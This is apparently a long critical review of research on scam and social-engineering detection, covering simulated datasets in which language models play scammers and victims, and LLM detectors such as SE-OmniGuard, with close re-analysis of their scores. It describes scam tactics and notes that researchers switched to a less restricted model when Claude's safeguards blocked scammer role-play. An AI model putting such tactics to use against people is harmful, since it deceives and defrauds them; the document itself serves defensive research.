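Here V(i) is the target's reply and P is the personality. The formula doesn't include the attacker's goal, whereas in most SEConvo conversations the LLM that wrote the target's replies had access to it. Unlike SEConvo's prompts, SE-VSim's also don't tell targets to be gullible.

Each conversation stops after ten turns. The researchers produced benign versions by keeping the role and removing the malicious goal. The three roles and three kinds of information make nine combinations, each with 100 malicious and 50 benign conversations, for a total of 900 malicious and 450 benign.

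The labels "malicious" and "benign" come directly from the attacker agent's instructions. SEConvo's annotators sometimes disagreed with labels of this kind, so even a careful reader might not score perfectly on SE-VSim. Kumarage and colleagues did not measure how well people do.

### Three degrees of success

Two people read all 900 malicious conversations and rated how far each attack had succeeded.

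- **Highly successful (3):** the target gives away sensitive information.
- **Partially successful (2):** the target shares nothing sensitive but seems to believe the attacker and may be open to further contact.
- **Unsuccessful (1):** the target resists and knows not to release such information without proper checks.

GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, served as a third annotator for the same conversations. Its instructions included clarifications that the human annotators had asked for. Agreement among the three annotators (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.796, which Kumarage and colleagues take as evidence that an LLM can provide reliable labels for this task.

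The kappa of 0.796 supports them fairly well. Kappa for three annotators is roughly the average of the kappas for the three pairs, and GPT-4o-mini belongs to two of those pairs. Even if the two human annotators had agreed perfectly, the model's kappas with them would have to average about 0.69 to produce 0.796. A separate kappa for the two people would show whether the model was as reliable as a human annotator.

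The middle category covers more than trust-building without a request. Under the guidelines, an attack is partially successful if the target refuses to share sensitive information but agrees to a phone call, even if the attacker openly asked for the information. The attackers had no instructions to save the request for a later conversation, and they had only ten turns to steal something. Many of the partial successes may therefore be failed thefts that left the target friendly, rather than the patient trust-building that begins a romance-baiting scam.

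Real scammers also seem to be gentler. *Victim as a Service* (2025) describes a system that replied to scammers who had made contact unprompted. An LLM then sorted the conversations by how the scammer tried to build trust. Most often, scammers tried to be likeable and find things in common, often while expressing care. Threats, urgency and claims of authority were far less common. A detector that does well against SE-VSim's "highly aggressive" attackers may have learned little about this approach.

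### Why partial successes are the hardest to detect

The detectors caught unsuccessful attacks most easily, because an attacker who meets resistance tends to repeat the request more and more openly. Fully successful attacks were also easier to detect than partially successful ones, since the target had usually disclosed something sensitive by then. Partially successful attacks were the hardest to detect because, according to Kumarage and colleagues, they often involve gradual trust-building and subtle manipulation, with few explicit requests.

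A detector has the clearest evidence when the target is already resisting or has already given the information away. Unfortunately, it has the least evidence when the target is friendly but has not yet disclosed anything, which is when a warning would help most.

The wording of the test adds to the difficulty. The prompt given to ordinary LLMs defined a conversation as malicious if someone was trying to elicit sensitive information for illegitimate reasons. If a fake recruiter chatted pleasantly for ten turns without asking for anything, a model that answered "benign" would be following its instructions, but the test would mark it wrong because the recruiter had a hidden goal. If that goal had no effect on the messages, no detector could find it by reading them.

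### How SE-OmniGuard decides

SE-OmniGuard divides the work between three small models and a larger one. The small models are all copies of Llama 3 8B, which can run on a single computer. Each of these "worker agents" reads the conversation and answers one yes-or-no question, with a short reason.

1. **Personality.** Is the person who started the conversation trying to exploit the target's particular weaknesses? This worker also receives a description of the target's personality.
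2. **Tactics.** Is that person using a known manipulation tactic, such as urgency, flattery or a claim to authority? This worker receives a list of tactics.
3. **Information.** Is that person trying to extract personal, financial or security-related details?

A "control agent", GPT-4o-mini, then reads the three reports and the conversation, and rates how malicious the conversation seems on a scale from 1 to 10. None of the models receives labelled examples.

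SE-OmniGuard's advantage over ConvoSentinel is clearest when the attacker makes no request. If a recruiter flatters an agreeable target and hints at a great favour to come, ConvoSentinel's extra steps contribute nothing. SE-OmniGuard's third worker would answer no, but the other two could still answer yes, and the control agent might give a high score based on their reasons.

### Working out what the scores mean

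Kumarage and colleagues describe a test set of 900 conversations with the same mix as the whole dataset, which would be 600 malicious and 300 benign. The scores don't fit that mix. For conversations with journalists, GPT-4o without examples had an accuracy of 0.520 and an F1 of 0.077. If each role had 200 malicious and 100 benign conversations, accuracy could be at most 0.36 with an F1 that low.

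With 100 of each, the scores fit exactly if the model caught four attacks, missed 96 and raised no false alarms:

accuracy = (4 + 100)/200 = 0.520

F1 = (2 × 4)/(2 × 4 + 96) = 0.077

The other roles fit the same pattern, so the scores probably come from 300 malicious and 300 benign conversations. The researchers may have left out half of the malicious ones to balance the test. If so, how they chose which to keep could affect the scores, because some attacks are much harder to detect than others.

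The last two columns below show how many attacks each detector caught and how many benign conversations it flagged. Both are calculated from accuracy and F1 for the malicious class, which are enough on a balanced test.

| Detector | Accuracy | F1 | Attacks caught (of 300) | Benign flagged (of 300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no examples | 0.520 | 0.407 | 99 | 87 |
| Llama 3, two examples | 0.580 | 0.679 | 267 | 219 |
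| GPT-4o, no examples | 0.578 | 0.271 | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, two examples | 0.668 | 0.517 | 109 | 3 |
| ConvoSentinel with GPT-4o | 0.680 | 0.640 | uncertain | uncertain |
| SE-OmniGuard | 0.813 | 0.815 | about 246 | about 58 |
| Flagging everything | 0.500 | 0.667 | 300 | 300 |

Llama 3 with two examples has the second-highest F1 of the real detectors, but it flagged nearly three-quarters of the benign conversations, and its F1 is only 0.012 higher than the F1 from flagging every conversation. GPT-4o without examples raised no false alarms but missed more than four in five attacks.

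GPT-4o with two examples in its prompt probably did slightly better than its reported overall accuracy. Its accuracy on recruiters is 0.720 in the main results but 0.745 in a more detailed table, and only 0.745 is consistent with its F1. Using 0.745 raises its overall accuracy to 0.677, practically the same as ConvoSentinel's. ConvoSentinel's extra steps therefore added almost no accuracy over two-example prompting on this dataset.

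ConvoSentinel's F1 of 0.640 is probably not comparable with the others. Few-shot Llama 3 and SE-OmniGuard have F1 scores above their accuracy, which is impossible for macro F1 on a balanced test, so their scores must be for the malicious class alone. ConvoSentinel's score is probably a macro F1, because its developers reported macro F1 as their overall measure and its F1 doesn't exceed its accuracy for any role.

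Macro F1 can differ greatly from the F1 for the malicious class. On journalists, ConvoSentinel had an accuracy of 0.61 and an F1 of 0.54. If that is a macro F1, ConvoSentinel may have caught all 100 attacks and flagged 78 benign conversations, which would be a malicious-class F1 of 0.72, or caught 22 attacks and flagged no benign conversations, which would be 0.36. SE-OmniGuard's lead doesn't depend on this, since its macro F1 works out at 0.81.

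The researchers may also have tested a different model from the one named in their tables. The tables list GPT-4o, but the description of the experiment and the settings for SE-OmniGuard's control agent list GPT-4o-mini, so the "GPT-4o" scores probably belong to the smaller model. Either way, the scores are poor evidence about current models. In a test by Xu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 intervened in 231 of 240 scams and only one of 60 legitimate conversations, although those scams, unlike attacks that only build trust, lead up to a harmful request.

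### Where the improvement came from

SE-OmniGuard's accuracy was 0.133 higher than ConvoSentinel's, a difference of about 80 conversations out of 600. This is too large to be a sampling accident, since the 95 per cent margin is about 0.05. The lead comes almost entirely from two roles, recruiters (0.865 compared with 0.690) and journalists (0.835 compared with 0.610). On funders the accuracies were 0.740 and 0.710, a difference well within the margin for 200 conversations.

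Most of the false alarms were in the funder role. SE-OmniGuard flagged about 42 of the 100 benign funders, 11 of the recruiters and 5 of the journalists. A real funder has good reasons to ask about budgets and unpublished work, which may explain the difference. Even the overall false-positive rate of 19 per cent would be too high for a service that checked every conversation. If one conversation in a hundred were an attack, about 24 of every 25 flags would be wrong.

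Kumarage and colleagues credit the improvement to the workers, each of which analyzes one aspect of the conversation. That is plausible, but SE-OmniGuard differs from the ordinary LLMs in several ways at once. It receives three reports, a list of tactics, and a description of the target. It also gives a score from 1 to 10, whereas the ordinary LLMs had to answer in one word.

The score alone might account for much of the gain. A model that misses 253 attacks and raises no false alarms labels too few conversations malicious, and a lower threshold would probably help. A numerical score lets the researchers set that threshold. They don't report the threshold or how they chose it, and choosing it on the test conversations would make the results look somewhat better than they should. They could test the score's effect by asking GPT-4o-mini for a score without any reports from the workers.

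Kumarage and colleagues say that using small models as workers saves a significant amount of money, but they give no costs or token counts. The control agent still reads the whole conversation, plus three reports, so SE-OmniGuard must cost more than a single question to GPT-4o-mini. It saves money only compared with having the larger model do all four jobs.

The experiment used finished conversations, so the accuracy of 0.813 is for recognising an attack afterwards. Kitware's *2025 Conference on Language Modeling* (2025), which announced the paper's workshop presentation, describes SE-OmniGuard as able to "detect and mitigate SE attempts in real time", but the experiment did not test real-time detection and included no warnings to targets.

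### Are conscientious people easier to deceive?

In the simulation, attacks were more often highly successful against targets who were highly agreeable or highly conscientious. Attacks on extraverted or open targets tended to be moderately successful. Disagreeable targets were less likely to immediately disclose information to someone posing as a funder, but many were partly persuaded. Kumarage and colleagues argue that these patterns match research on real people, and that the simulation therefore captures real vulnerabilities.

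The match is reasonable for agreeableness but doubtful for conscientiousness. The paper's review of earlier research lists *low* conscientiousness as a risk, but its results section presents the opposite finding as consistent with the literature, on the grounds that conscientious people follow rules and directives even when an attacker has invented them.

In *How the big five psychological factors affect phishing*, Gordon and Russ-Eft (2024) reviewed 16 studies of how people respond to phishing emails. For each Big Five trait, they counted how many studies found that a higher level made people more vulnerable, less vulnerable or neither.

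| Higher level of | More vulnerable | No clear link | Less vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Conscientiousness | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Extraversion | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Agreeableness | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Neuroticism | 8 | 8 | 0 |

A count like this gives small and large studies equal weight, and results also depend on the type of study. Most of the evidence that conscientiousness protects people comes from experiments in which participants judged pictures of emails. When researchers sent people real emails to see who responded, conscientiousness mostly made no difference.

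One of those field experiments supports the simulation. Memon, Nov and Halevi (2015), in *Spear-phishing in the wild*, sent a targeted phishing email to employees and found that conscientiousness was the factor most strongly correlated with falling for it. Gordon and Russ-Eft point out that the email was about a time-sheet problem that needed quick attention, which an orderly person would deal with at once. Conscientiousness may make people more vulnerable to some pretexts and less vulnerable to others. A funder's request to complete a form is more like the time-sheet email than a message about a lottery win is.

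*It's the deceiver and the receiver* suggests that many of these studies may also conflict because each used only one phishing message. It cites an experiment with 50 emails and 58 people in which the correlations between personality and susceptibility were all weak, between −0.11 and 0.18. With so many conflicting results, the simulation would have matched some studies whatever it showed, so agreement with selected studies is a weak test of its realism.

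The character sketches alone may have produced the result. The conscientious target pays great attention to detail and is known for "finishing important tasks promptly". An LLM playing that character may well treat an attacker's request as a task to finish. The sketch contains nothing about respecting confidentiality or checking who is asking, which real conscientious people might also do. A character who is always willing to help others will presumably help an attacker too. Kumarage and colleagues acknowledge that LLMs can be overly agreeable and can misrepresent real attacks.

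Some of the findings also rest on small samples. Kumarage and colleagues describe highly conscientious targets as "significantly more vulnerable" to funders but report no statistical test. Each character faced a malicious funder in only 30 conversations, so a success rate of 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. More conversations would reduce that margin, but they would still show only how Mixtral-8x22B, which played both parties, portrays a personality described in a few sentences.

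### What a detector gains from knowing the target

SE-OmniGuard receives a description of the target's personality as input. Malicious and benign conversations both cover all five traits, so the description doesn't reveal the label. It can only help the first worker notice that someone is exploiting a weakness. But the attacker agent's prompt contains no information about the target's personality, so the attacker can tailor its messages only to what the target writes within ten turns. The worker could read those same messages without the description.

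A platform would have to infer the personality of every user it protected. Kumarage and colleagues suggest doing this from past interactions or patterns of behaviour, but leave it for future work. The personality model in CSE-ARS, an earlier attempt, did little better than guessing. A more accurate model would raise a privacy problem, because the platform would have to analyse people's private messages for signs of anxiety or compliance. It would then hold a record of who is easiest to deceive and how, which attackers would have a strong reason to steal.

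The benefit might not justify that. In *Personality traits as predictors of vulnerability to persuasion in social engineering*, Muhanad, Abuelezz and colleagues (2025) gave 329 people in the Gulf states and 322 in the UK a ten-item personality questionnaire and 12 scenarios, six with a persuasion technique and six with a neutral version of it. Participants rated how much they trusted the person making the request and how likely they were to comply. Personality predicted their answers only weakly in both groups, and the researchers suggest that it may not be an important basis for personalised protection. A stronger effect could still exist, because ten items measure personality only roughly and people may behave differently in a real conversation. But a platform would probably have an even rougher measure.

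Kumarage and colleagues report no test of SE-OmniGuard without the personality worker, or with a description of the wrong personality. They could run both tests on their existing conversations to find out whether the worker is useful. If accuracy stayed near 0.81 in both, a platform could keep only the other two workers and would not need to profile anyone.

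## Large sets of simulated scam conversations

SEConvo and SE-VSim each have fewer than 1,500 conversations, all set on LinkedIn. Two datasets from 2026 are several times larger and cover scams from fake kidnappings to fake romances. Every conversation in them is a scam, so they can't be used to test whether a detector wrongly flags harmless conversations.

### COVA-X: scams aimed at older people

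*An Expanded Synthetic Conversation Dataset for Multi-Turn Smishing Detection* (Lochstampfor and Roy, 2026) presents COVA-X, a set of 10,985 conversations. It extends COVA, a set of 3,201 conversations that Lochstampfor and Roy introduced in *A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection* (2026). Smishing is phishing by text message, though the dialogues simulate phone calls.

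The researchers first asked Claude to play the scammer, but its safeguards interfered. They switched to Qwen 2.5 14B, a model that runs on a single gaming graphics card. One copy plays the attacker, with a scam type and a false identity. Another plays an older target, whose profile sets traits such as trust and awareness of scams. The copies take turns, and each receives the conversation so far. The researchers discarded conversations with fewer than ten turns, which removed those where the target hung up at once.

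A program then labels how the target responded. "Complied" means the target agreed to the scammer's demands, and "partial" means the target engaged without fully committing. "Rejected" covers targets who tried to verify the story, recognised the scam or refused quickly.

| Scam | Conversations | Complied | Partial | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 1,934 | 13% | 48% | 39% |
| Government impersonation | 1,545 | 13% | 30% | 57% |
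| Medicare (US health insurance) | 1,490 | 17% | 25% | 58% |
| Grandchild in trouble | 1,376 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| Bank impersonation | 1,360 | 13% | 28% | 60% |
| Virtual kidnapping | 1,330 | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| Lottery | 975 | 20% | 49% | 31% |
| Investment | 975 | 9% | 72% | 19% |

In virtual kidnapping, the caller pretends to hold a relative hostage. Lochstampfor and Roy attribute its high compliance rate to emotional pressure on the target. But they found that Qwen often dropped its assigned character under this pressure, so targets instructed to be sceptical gave in. Even after cleaning, 46.5 per cent of the kidnapping conversations had defects, such as attackers repeating themselves almost word for word. The 33 per cent compliance rate is therefore better evidence of how Qwen behaves than of how older people do.

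The labels are uncertain too. An audit of the first COVA found that 49.8 per cent were wrong. The labelling program had, for example, counted "I don't have my credit card right now" as compliance. For COVA-X the researchers corrected only 439 labels, about 4 per cent, and describe this as a 12.7-fold improvement. But an expanded set of checks flagged another 5,734 possible errors, which they set aside because these would need to be reviewed by hand. The 4 per cent is therefore the share of labels they changed, not the error rate.

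### Did word counts match larger models?

Both papers are about smishing detection, but their classifiers predict the target's response. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, used weighted counts of words and two-word phrases, plus 28 other features such as the number of turns. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, processed the last 512 tokens of each conversation, while Longformer, a language model built for long texts, processed the whole conversation.

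| | COVA accuracy | COVA macro F1 | COVA-X accuracy | COVA-X macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the commonest response | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| XGBoost with word counts | 0.725 | 0.691 | 0.784 | 0.756 |
| DistilBERT | 0.698 | 0.674 | 0.775 | 0.763 |
| Longformer | 0.698 | 0.667 | 0.797 | 0.779 |

XGBoost, using word counts, scored highest on COVA, and Longformer scored highest on the larger COVA-X. Lochstampfor and Roy conclude that this directly confirms their earlier prediction that language models need more conversations to show their advantage, but the gaps are too small to support that. XGBoost led by about nine of 324 test conversations on COVA (2.8 percentage points), and Longformer led by 14 of 1,099 on COVA-X (1.3 points). The 95 per cent margins are about 7 and 3 points if the two models' results are treated as separate samples. In a paired comparison, Longformer's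 lead would be significant only if there were no more than about 45 conversations on which exactly one model was right, which is unlikely because each model got more than 220 wrong. The researchers also changed the prompts, target profiles and labels between the two datasets, so even a clear reversal would not isolate the effect of size.

Simple word counts roughly matched the larger models overall, but Longformer recognised 128 of the 166 targets who complied, compared with 108 for XGBoost. The paper reports that Longformer had the best F1 for every class, but its figures show that DistilBERT scored higher on compliance and XGBoost scored higher on rejection.

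Word counts probably work well partly because the labels come from rules about words and phrases. A classifier that counts words can partly reconstruct those rules without modeling how the scam develops.

### Eight models deceiving one another

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, simulated 18,648 dialogues to study how attackers and targets respond to each other. They used ERNIE 4.0, SparkDesk 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.6, Grok 4, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen-Max. Each model attacked itself and every other model in English and Chinese, in dialogues of at most ten turns. The researchers left out OpenAI's GPT models because they refused, from the first turn, to play a scammer.

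The ten scam types come from case descriptions by China's Ministry of Public Security, with about 1,865 dialogues for each:

- money and work: fake investments, loans, credit-report problems and payments for simple online tasks
- trade: fake customer service for online shops, fake delivery agents and fake sellers of video-game items
- personal and official contacts: romance scams and people posing as acquaintances, police or other officials.

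The attacking model reported how each dialogue ended, and two annotators checked its answer against the text.

| Outcome | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| The scam succeeded | 4.1% | 5.4% |
| The target identified it as a scam | 37.9% | 32.6% |
| No clear result | 29.6% | 41.3% |
| The dialogue broke down | 28.4% | 20.7% |

Most breakdowns occurred because a model's safety rules interrupted the role-play. Excluding breakdowns, the success rates would be 5.7 and 6.8 per cent, still far below the rate in SEConvo, where about nine in ten targets gave away at least some information. The prompts help to explain the difference. SEConvo's prompt told targets to be gullible, whereas a sample prompt from Yuan and colleagues mentions someone "who claims to be" from customer service and tells the target not to provide real sensitive information.

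Success rates also differed greatly between models. Claude was the most successful attacker in English, with a success rate of 14.5 per cent, and as a target it fell for only 1.5 per cent of English scams. Qwen-Max almost never succeeded as an attacker but fell for 16.5 per cent of English scams. Yuan and colleagues caution that these rates do not estimate how well scams work on people.

### Sensible questions to the wrong person

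To study tactics, the researchers used software to group dialogues by topic. Two people then assigned the topics to ten kinds of attacker tactic and ten kinds of defence, and agreed fairly well (Cohen's kappa 0.77). One dialogue can count towards several kinds.

| Share of coded dialogues | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker** | | |
| Moves the target to a private channel | 81% | 84% |
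| Displays false credentials | 78% | 84% |
| Creates urgency | 51% | 78% |
| Builds rapport | 17% | 20% |
| **Target** | | |
| Resists changing channel | 95% | 71% |
| Questions credentials | 78% | 74% |
| Seeks independent verification | 48% | 53% |
| Delays | 38% | 54% |
| Is ready to leave | 0% | 2% |

The attackers' instructions included some of these tactics, so the figures don't show which tactics an LLM would choose on its own. For example, the sample prompt for a fake customer service agent has instructions to move people to WeChat or QQ and to threaten them with missed deadlines. Rapport-building is also rare, so this dataset, like SEConvo, contains little of the friendly phase that is hardest to detect.

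One printed dialogue shows how a defence can fail. Grok 4 plays an investment adviser and Llama 3.1 405B plays the target, who asks about security, reviews and contact with existing clients. The adviser describes the encryption, mentions testimonials and says that privacy rules prevent any contact. The target asks whether it can start with a small sum, and soon agrees to make a test deposit. The target's questions were sensible, but it asked only the scammer and accepted unsupported answers.

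Targets also rarely tried to leave the conversation. Dialogues without a clear result lasted more than nine of the ten permitted turns, so many stopped only because of the limit. A real scammer could have continued the next day. Yuan and colleagues calculate how often each defence follows each tactic, but not how often each defence stops the scam, so readers can't use their data to rank the defences. They have also withheld the full dialogues to prevent misuse, so other researchers can't train detectors on them.

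### Resisting a scam and detecting one

*Fraud-R1* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 LLMs, now old, on prewritten fraudulent messages. DeepSeek-R1 generated 2,141 opening messages in English and Chinese from 146 real cases, each with three follow-ups that add credibility, urgency and emotional appeal, for 8,564 texts in all. A model receives the next text only if it asks for more details, and it fails if it accepts the request or has not identified the fraud after four rounds. Each model played both an assistant advising a user and the fraudster's target. On fake job offers, GPT-4o succeeded 76.7 per cent of the time as an adviser but only 1.3 per cent as the job seeker. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model overall, fell from 97.7 to 73.7 per cent.

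How well a model resists scams as a target is a poor guide to how well it detects them as an adviser, even though the messages were the same in both roles. A target can avoid doing what the scammer wants without recognising the scam. In the English dialogues of Yuan and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 fell for 0.8 per cent of scams, slightly fewer than Claude, but it identified only 30 per cent as scams, compared with Claude's 61 per cent. A platform that chose its detector by how rarely the model was deceived might therefore pick the one that identifies about half as many scams.

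A detector observes conversations between other people and must recognise harmless ones as well as scams. All the cases in *Fraud-R1* are fraudulent, so it doesn't test whether a model can recognise harmless conversations, and an adviser that called every message a fraud would get a perfect score.

### High scores for the wrong reasons

Training a detector on COVA-X requires adding harmless conversations from another source. The classifier can then learn to recognise where a conversation came from instead of whether it is a scam. COVA-X makes this easy because faulty early prompts gave 1,060 of its government, Medicare and kidnapping conversations an opening meant for a different scam, such as "Hi Grandma". A classifier could learn to associate this greeting with fake tax officials, which would not help it detect real tax scams.

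A model could also use the target profiles as a shortcut. Each scam type has five profiles, two of which have a fixed outcome. Carol is meant to refuse quickly, and George is meant to recognise the scam. Unless the researchers removed the names before training, a word-count model could learn to predict rejection from the name "Carol". The 28 extra features include the target's demographics, which might identify the same profiles. Some of the improvement from COVA to COVA-X may therefore come from recognising the profiles.

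Differences in topic can have the same effect. Suppose that 90 per cent of the scams in a balanced test mention money, but only 5 per cent of the harmless conversations do. A classifier that flags every mention of money would have a recall of 0.90, a precision of 0.95 and an F1 of 0.92. If the same classifier were tested on the same scams, but the harmless conversations came from a bank's help desk and 90 per cent of them mentioned money, its precision would be 0.50 and its F1 would be 0.64.

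Shen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment*, tested five LLMs that judged Chinese phone calls as they unfolded. Precision was between 0.94 and 1.00 on transcripts of real calls. It was between 0.70 and 0.94 on simulated calls, which were harder to judge because the harmless ones deliberately included suspicious words such as "payment". A realistic test therefore needs harmless conversations that resemble scams, even when it uses real data.

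Some simulated datasets are so easy that they are barely useful for comparing detectors. In *AI-in-the-Loop* (2025), a small neural network had an F1 of at least 0.998 on each of four sets of simulated scam dialogues. Human annotators did not agree that well on SEConvo, which suggests that the scams in these four sets are obvious or that the network found shortcuts. A perfect score on one simulated set is also a poor predictor of performance on another. In the same paper, Llama Guard 2, after further training, classified one of the four sets perfectly but flagged between 70 and 84 per cent of the harmless conversations in the other three.

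SEConvo and SE-VSim each use one model to write both the scams and the harmless conversations, which removes some of these shortcuts. But results on such conversations cannot show whether a detector would recognise a scam written by another model or a person.

### Do detectors work on other data?

No published study appears to have trained a detector on simulated conversations and then tested it on real private chats that include harmless ones. Lochstampfor and Roy leave validation on real transcripts to future work. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* trained its detector on 948 simulated customer-service conversations, expanded to 2,277, and tested it on another 167 from the same source. A security company had based these conversations on real fraud investigations because privacy rules prevented it from sharing the originals. The paper argues that institutions could apply the detector directly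 to their own conversations, but reports no such test. Sun and colleagues, who used victims' reports instead, warn that simulated data often diverges from real scams.

Tests across datasets give some idea of the risk. One of Eder's scam email classifiers did much worse on a second collection, but another, trained on the second collection and tested on the first, did no worse. ConvoSentinel scored 0.80 on SEConvo and at most 0.64 on SE-VSim, where a different model wrote the conversations. SE-VSim also contains a different kind of attack, so the change of model may not be the cause of the drop.

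*Social Engineering Attack Detection in Corporate Communications* (2026) tests transfer more systematically, though on emails. It repeatedly leaves one source of emails out of the training data and tests a word-based classifier on that source. The AUC ranged from 0.62 to 0.84 and averaged 0.71, close to the 0.73 from a random split. On one source that contained only malicious emails, the classifier recognised 29 per cent of them. It could still rank emails by suspicion about as well as with a random split, but its alarm threshold did not suit the new source. A chat platform might have the same problem and need labelled examples from its own users to set a new threshold.

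The closest test on real chats used a detector that had not learned from simulated conversations. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) describes a system that gives existing LLMs written instructions for tasks such as checking links and keeping a running summary of the chat. The system detected 108 of 110 real scam conversations from public reports and archives, and all 18 that ChatGPT wrote. It also detected all 83 chats in a separate collection of one researcher's exchanges with romance fraudsters.

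These results show that an LLM can recognise real scams without training on simulated ones. They are less informative about false alarms, partly because the romance collection has no harmless chats. In the main test, the system flagged four of 150 harmless conversations, or 2.7 per cent. Of those 150, 135 came from general collections of dialogue, and the researchers wrote the other 15 to resemble scams. According to the paper's error analysis, all four false alarms were among those 15, which implies a rate of 27 per cent on the difficult conversations and zero on the rest. A single prompt containing the whole transcript was as accurate as the full system (97.8 per cent), which also suggests that most of the test was easy.

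The scam conversations were also longer, with a median of 14 turns against 8 for the harmless ones. To check whether length explained the result, Adnan and colleagues looked at conversations of at most eight turns. The system still caught 96.3 per cent of these scams and flagged 3.2 per cent of the harmless conversations, so length was probably not the main clue.

They then wrote a further 76 harmless conversations that begin like scams, with messages from recruiters, bank alerts or texts to a wrong number. The system flagged five, or 6.6 per cent, including two of the ten wrong-number chats. They call this a realistic upper bound on false alarms in use, but 76 invented conversations cannot establish one, and their own 95 per cent interval extends to 14.5 per cent. The set includes no online dating conversations. In the real romance scams, the system typically raised its first alarm after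 six turns, but nobody has measured how often it would flag two people honestly getting to know each other.

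## Warning the target before the harmful request

Correctly detecting a romance scam doesn't protect the target if the warning comes after the last payment. The chat before that point is often long enough to allow an earlier warning. Adnan and colleagues tested their system on 83 chats with romance fraudsters, which had a median of 469 messages even after the researchers removed everything that came after the fraud had succeeded or been discovered. When the system checked each message in isolation, it caught about 7 per cent of these scams, on average at turn 313. The full system, which also kept a running summary of the chat, typically raised its first alarm at turn 6.

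The timing also depends on the model. When the researchers replaced DeepSeek-V3.1 with Qwen2.5-72B, the first alarm came at turn 15 on average instead of turn 9.

Sun and colleagues found much less time for a warning in the scams they reconstructed from victims' reports. At a false-positive rate of 10 per cent, the detectors raised their first alarm between 1.3 and 2.0 turns before the scammer tried to collect. A rule that only counted turns gave 1.8 turns' notice and ranked turns by closeness to the request better (AUC 0.78) than any of the four LLMs tested without examples (0.63 to 0.70). A trained BERT model ranked turns best (0.83) but gave slightly less notice (1.5 turns). One turn in a victim's summary may cover days of chatting, so these figures don't show how much time a target would have.

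### Why live detectors raise more false alarms

A live detector makes a new decision after every message, and a single false alarm is enough to interrupt a harmless conversation. Suppose each check has a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent. In a conversation with 15 checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.98^15 = 0.26

Checks of the same conversation aren't independent, so the true figure would probably be lower. But phone-call tests by Shen and colleagues fit this pattern. On simulated calls, four of their five LLMs had a precision of only 0.70 to 0.77 when they judged each call as it unfolded. The same five models scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on finished transcripts in an earlier study, although differences in the prompts may explain part of the gap.

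Repeated checks also give a detector more chances to catch a scam. Doubao, a Chinese model, caught 98 per cent of the real scam calls when it checked them live, but only 72 per cent when it checked finished transcripts.

Shen and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms by letting the models answer "uncertain". In one harmless call about rebooking a flight, the detector had raised an alarm when the agent mentioned a payment. With the new option, it waited and correctly classified the call as safe. Precision on simulated calls rose from 0.70 to 0.85 for ERNIE, but only from 0.76 to 0.77 for GPT-4o. Recall, which had been at least 0.98 for every model, fell to as low as 0.90, and some warnings came later.

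### Attacks that count only when the target acts

To decide whether a warning came in time, researchers have to define when the harm occurs, which ConvoSentinel's score after five messages doesn't do.

Tewari, Arachchilage and colleagues (2026), in *From Trust to Compromise*, define harm by what the target does outside the chat. They point out that earlier simulators focus on requests for personal information within the conversation. In their simulator, PhishSim, an attack succeeds only if the simulated target acts outside the chat, such as by entering login details on a malicious site. The attacks run over several turns. They use Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to *SoK*, a review by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025).

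A step outside the conversation, such as logging in, is easier to verify than compliance expressed in words. The program that labelled the COVA conversations often misjudged verbal compliance, and a target who promises to log in may never do it. The outside step in PhishSim makes it clearer whether an attack succeeded in the simulation. But the target is an LLM with no real account to lose, so the results don't show how often the attack would succeed with people.

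Tewari and colleagues also built PhishGate, a detector that scores the risk of a chat while it is going on. Several LLM agents look for manipulation tactics and estimate how serious the threat is. PhishGate runs a consistency check only on ambiguous cases, using relevant material that it retrieves for the model.

With four different LLMs, PhishGate detected malicious dialogues better than a real-time baseline, but Tewari and colleagues describe LLM-based defences as both promising and brittle. Better detection also doesn't guarantee earlier warnings, since a system could flag more attacks but only after the target had entered a password.

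### One apartment, five versions

Xu and colleagues use an earlier deadline, the first message that asks for the harmful action. Their benchmark has 300 conversations about renting a home online, from 20 scenario families. Each family has a legitimate version and four versions with a different failure:

- **False authority:** the contact is not who they claim to be, or has no authority to act for the landlord or organisation.
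- **No control of the property:** the contact may be genuine but has no authority over this particular property or application.
- **Insufficient verification:** the contact's identity and control of the property are not in doubt, but there is too little independent evidence to proceed safely.
- **Unauthorised payment path:** everything else is in order, but the contact sends the renter to an unauthorised site or account.

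In one family of scenarios, a renter applies for Unit 4B, a studio apartment at Willow Hall managed by Northwood Residential. The contact is Maya Chen. The detector also receives public records, such as Northwood's staff directory, the list of who handles each unit and the register of approved payment sites.

| Version | What the contact's messages say | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | The application has final approval, and the renter should continue on the official site | Everything is in order |
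| False authority | The contact handles the unit from an email address at another company | Nothing links the contact to Northwood's authorised staff |
| No control of the property | Maya's office handles the unit | Maya works for Northwood, but a different team handles the unit |
| Insufficient verification | The application has final approval | Only the preliminary review is complete |
| Unauthorised payment path | The renter should use an outside screening site | The site is not the approved one |

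The revealing message comes at turn 6, and at turn 8 Maya asks the renter to upload documents and pay the application fee. Each version comes in three styles. The suspicious style adds pressure, such as a deadline that afternoon; the neutral style uses ordinary language; and the reassuring style mentions details such as a leasing dashboard. With 20 families, five versions of each and three styles per version, there are 300 conversations, of which 240 count as scams and 60 as legitimate.

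In the first three faulty versions, which are meant to be scams, Maya tells the renter to pay through Northwood's official site, just as in the legitimate version, so an attacker would gain nothing from that payment. In the third, a genuine employee responsible for the unit asks for the documents too early, which could be a clerical mistake. The other families seem to have the same problem, because under the benchmark's rules only the fourth failure is supposed to involve a bad payment path.

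### Continue, verify, warn or stop

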